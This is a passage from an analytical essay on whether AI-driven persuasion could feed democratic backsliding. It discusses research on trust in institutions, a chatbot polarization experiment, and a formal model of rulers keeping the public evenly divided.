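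Backsliding might even make people value democracy more. The Niskanen Center's *Does the Public Respond to Threats to Democracy?* (2022) describes another study by Claassen, which found that support for democracy tends to rise when democracy declines and fall when it expands. However, *Revisiting the Evidence on Thermostatic Response to Democratic Change* (Hu, Tai and Solt, 2024) shows that this finding depends on subtle choices about how to code the survey answers. The Niskanen Center discussion also covers research by Sara Wallace Goodman, who found that only people on some partisan sides respond to threats such as foreign interference. A national average could therefore hide the fact that only half the public has become more supportive of democracy.

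### Distrust that institutions deserve

Some distrust protects democracy. Pippa Norris argues in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) that trusting a corrupt institution is as much of a mistake as distrusting an honest one. In the 25 countries on V-Dem's list where election bodies have lost independence, citizens who trust those bodies less than before are probably right to.

Norris finds that trust in institutions matches their performance more closely in open societies, where people can learn how those institutions behave. This suggests that checking whether trust still matches performance is a better way to look for harm from AI than asking whether average trust has fallen.

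In a hypothetical country, 80% of people trust an honest election commission and 40% trust a corrupt police force. A propaganda campaign then spreads fake evidence against the commission and flattering stories about the police, until 60% trust each. Average trust is still 60%, so a poll that averaged the two would show no change. But the public can no longer tell the honest institution from the corrupt one, and would be less likely to object if the government replaced the commission's members.

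Losing trust in an institution could also leave a country better off. For example, a chatbot might help people find court records and audit reports that reveal police misconduct, which would lower trust in the police. To tell whether a loss of trust is warranted, researchers would have to compare trust in each institution with independent evidence of how it behaves, such as audits or observers' reports. That is difficult because people disagree about which auditors and observers to believe.

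### What AI conversations do to anti-democratic attitudes

AI could contribute to backsliding without lowering trust in any institution if it made people more willing to break democratic rules for their own side. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, June 2026) measured this willingness in an experiment in which 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot spoke as a supporter of either the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant's view.

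Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported violence against the other party and undemocratic practices that would help their own. Neither measure differed meaningfully between the groups. Most answers were below 20, though, which left little room for a conversation to reduce them but plenty for it to increase them.

The conversations did change how people felt about the parties. Beforehand, participants rated their own party about 47 points warmer than the other one. Talking to an agreeable chatbot from the other party narrowed this gap by about 5 points, compared with talking to an agreeable one from their own. Most of the study's effects on polarization had disappeared a month or more later. Kim and colleagues note that earlier attempts to reduce polarization also often failed to change support for undemocratic practices. Evidently, disliking the other party less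 doesn't make people more committed to democratic rules, at least not straight away.

This result is only mildly reassuring about AI. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so the study could not have detected an effect common to all the conversations. The researchers had also told the chatbot to stay civil, and it argued about issues such as the economy rather than attacking democracy itself.

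A harsher test would be a chatbot that told people their opponents were planning to steal the next election. None of the AI persuasion experiments described so far tried this. Judging by Braley's results, the claim might make people more willing to cheat first. It could work on people who admire democracy, because it would present breaking the rules as a way to save democracy. AI could also spread the correction that Braley's team used, but many people might not believe good news about their opponents.

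### Cheaper persuasion for people in power

Outsiders who want to damage a democracy still have to find an audience, and AI has done little to make that cheaper. A government already has an audience, and it can do things that no foreign troll can, such as appointing election officials or threatening to take away a television station's licence. If AI makes persuasion cheaper for everyone, those who already hold office may be best placed to turn it into lasting power.

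*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a ruling elite can enact a policy only if at least half the public supports it. The elite can pay to shift opinion, and each extra point costs more than the one before. It also knows it may want a different policy later.

Suppose the cost of moving opinion is the square of the number of points, so 10 points cost 100 units and 20 points cost 400. A government has 70% support for its current policy, but there is a 50% chance that next year it will want the opposite policy, which only 30% support. If it waits, it has a 50% chance of paying 400 units to raise that support to 50%, or 200 on average. If it pays 100 now to lower support for the current policy to 60%, that policy still passes, and support for the opposite policy starts next year at 40%. The government then has a 50% chance of paying another 100, for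 an average total of 150.

The government therefore saves money by keeping the public close to evenly split, because it can then tip the majority either way at little cost. Cheaper persuasion makes it worth trying to shift a more united public. If getting its way is worth 400 units, and the cost of moving opinion is the square of the number of points moved, the government can afford to move opinion by 20 points. If AI cuts that cost by three-quarters, it can afford 40.

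If a rival may take power next, an evenly split public is a risk for the government, because the rival could win it over just as easily. The government may instead prefer to raise support for its own policy so high that the rival can't reverse the majority. If the rival can afford to move opinion by 20 points, the government would need about 70% support. In Kunievsky's simulations, however, once persuasion becomes cheap enough, neither side can keep the other from winning the public back, and opinion moves towards an even split again.

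The model shows that rulers could have a reason to divide the public, but not that they do so. It assumes that only the side in power can shift opinion, which is roughly true where the government controls the media and much less so where it doesn't. It also assumes that the shift lasts. In the chatbot experiments, most of the change in opinion disappeared within months, so dividing the public in advance would gain rulers little. And people who are evenly split over a policy don't necessarily hate each other or distrust parliament.

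A foreign campaign might use AI to make citizens distrust everyone in authority, but a leader trying to gain more power would more likely use it to raise trust in the government and lower trust in judges, journalists and election officials, who could block the attempt.

Outsiders can still matter if they help such a leader win office, as many Romanians feared in 2024. And controlling what people hear doesn't guarantee that a government will keep their support. Fidesz spent years restricting Hungary's press, yet voters gave 138 of the 199 seats in parliament to a party that had never run in a parliamentary election before.
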